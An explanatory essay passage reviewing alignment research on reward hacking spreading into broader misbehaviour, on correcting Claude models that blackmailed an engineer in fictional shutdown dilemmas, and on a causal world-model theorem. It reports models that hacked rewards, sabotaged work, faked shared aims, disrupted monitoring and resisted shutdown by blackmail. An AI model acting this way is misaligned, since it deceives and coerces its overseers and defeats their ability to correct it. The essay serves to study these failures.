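For language models, the question is whether a bad habit learned in some training environments changes behaviour elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking in production training environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises the study as finding that hacking led to strong and consistent misbehaviour in all its tests. The models cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged work and pretended to share their developers' aims.

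Three measures helped: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed. Inoculation prompting is the most informative about goals because it keeps the exploit and its reward but changes what the exploit implies about the model's attitude to instructions. If this changes behaviour elsewhere, what the model learns depends on more than which action was rewarded.

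The wider effect doesn't always appear. The same post describes an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to reproduce the study using four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models hacked rewards consistently, but broader misbehaviour, such as disrupting monitoring or framing a colleague, varied between models and between runs. According to the post's title, training with reinforcement learning alone produced hacking without egregious misalignment. A flawed reward can therefore lead to misbehaviour beyond reward hacking, but it is still unclear when it does.

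The effect may also be limited to certain contexts. *The behavioral selection model* mentions a model from Anthropic that was motivated to reward hack when coding but behaved well in chat. Testing such a model only in chat would miss the problem.

### Correcting behaviour on the test and elsewhere

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to correct the bad behavior that earlier Claude models sometimes showed in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of dilemma. A token is a word or part of a word.

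| Added training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

All the examples in the second row showed good behaviour in situations much like the test, yet they reduced misbehaviour by only a third. Examples that also explained the choice worked much better. The explanations appeared in the visible answer, not in hidden reasoning.

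Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can keep the test from detecting a problem without doing much to solve it.

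The advice data, in which a person faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think it through, led to better results on an audit as well as on the test. The quality of the answers was critical. Misbehaviour on the test rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

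One explanation is that too many different rules would produce good behaviour in one kind of dilemma. "Don't blackmail anyone in a story about being shut down" fits all of the examples, and so does a general concern for ethics. Adding reasons and a wider range of situations to the examples makes the narrow rule less plausible. An adaptive curriculum could have the same problem. If an adversary keeps finding failures that look alike, the agent may learn to recognise that kind of level and behave differently there.

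A simple form of variety also helped in the experiments. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more complicated instructions to existing safety environments, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools. The improvement was small but significant.

Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the blackmail on gaps in the safety training, which left the model to fall back on ideas about AI from its pretraining data. These results don't show that reward-seeking caused it. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI and documents about the constitution cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Such improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it.

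### What low regret reveals about an agent

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which things tend to occur together and also what would happen if someone intervened. The lower the regret, the more accurate the model has to be.

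The proof works by looking at when the agent changes its mind. Suppose the cheese is on the left with an unknown probability $p$ and otherwise on the right. With probability $q$, the designer intervenes and puts it on the right. A mouse with no regret should go left as long as

$$(1-q)\,p>\tfrac12.$$

If the mouse switches to the right when $q$ reaches 0.375, then $p$ must be 0.8. An observer who tries many such mixtures of interventions can reconstruct what the agent's choices imply about the causes of its payoff.

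The main theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the other variables that determine the payoff. A choice between two doors can be such a task. The theorem doesn't cover a mouse walking through a maze, because each move changes what the mouse sees and can do next.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only what the agent has to know, not what it wants. The task's definition includes the payoff. If the recorded reward always matches the cheese, a cheese-seeking mouse, a reward-seeking mouse and a mouse that fetches cheese only to avoid being retrained can all have low regret and the same causal model. If the changes include faulty tiles, low regret in recorded reward also requires the agent to know that a tile can trigger the reward without cheese.
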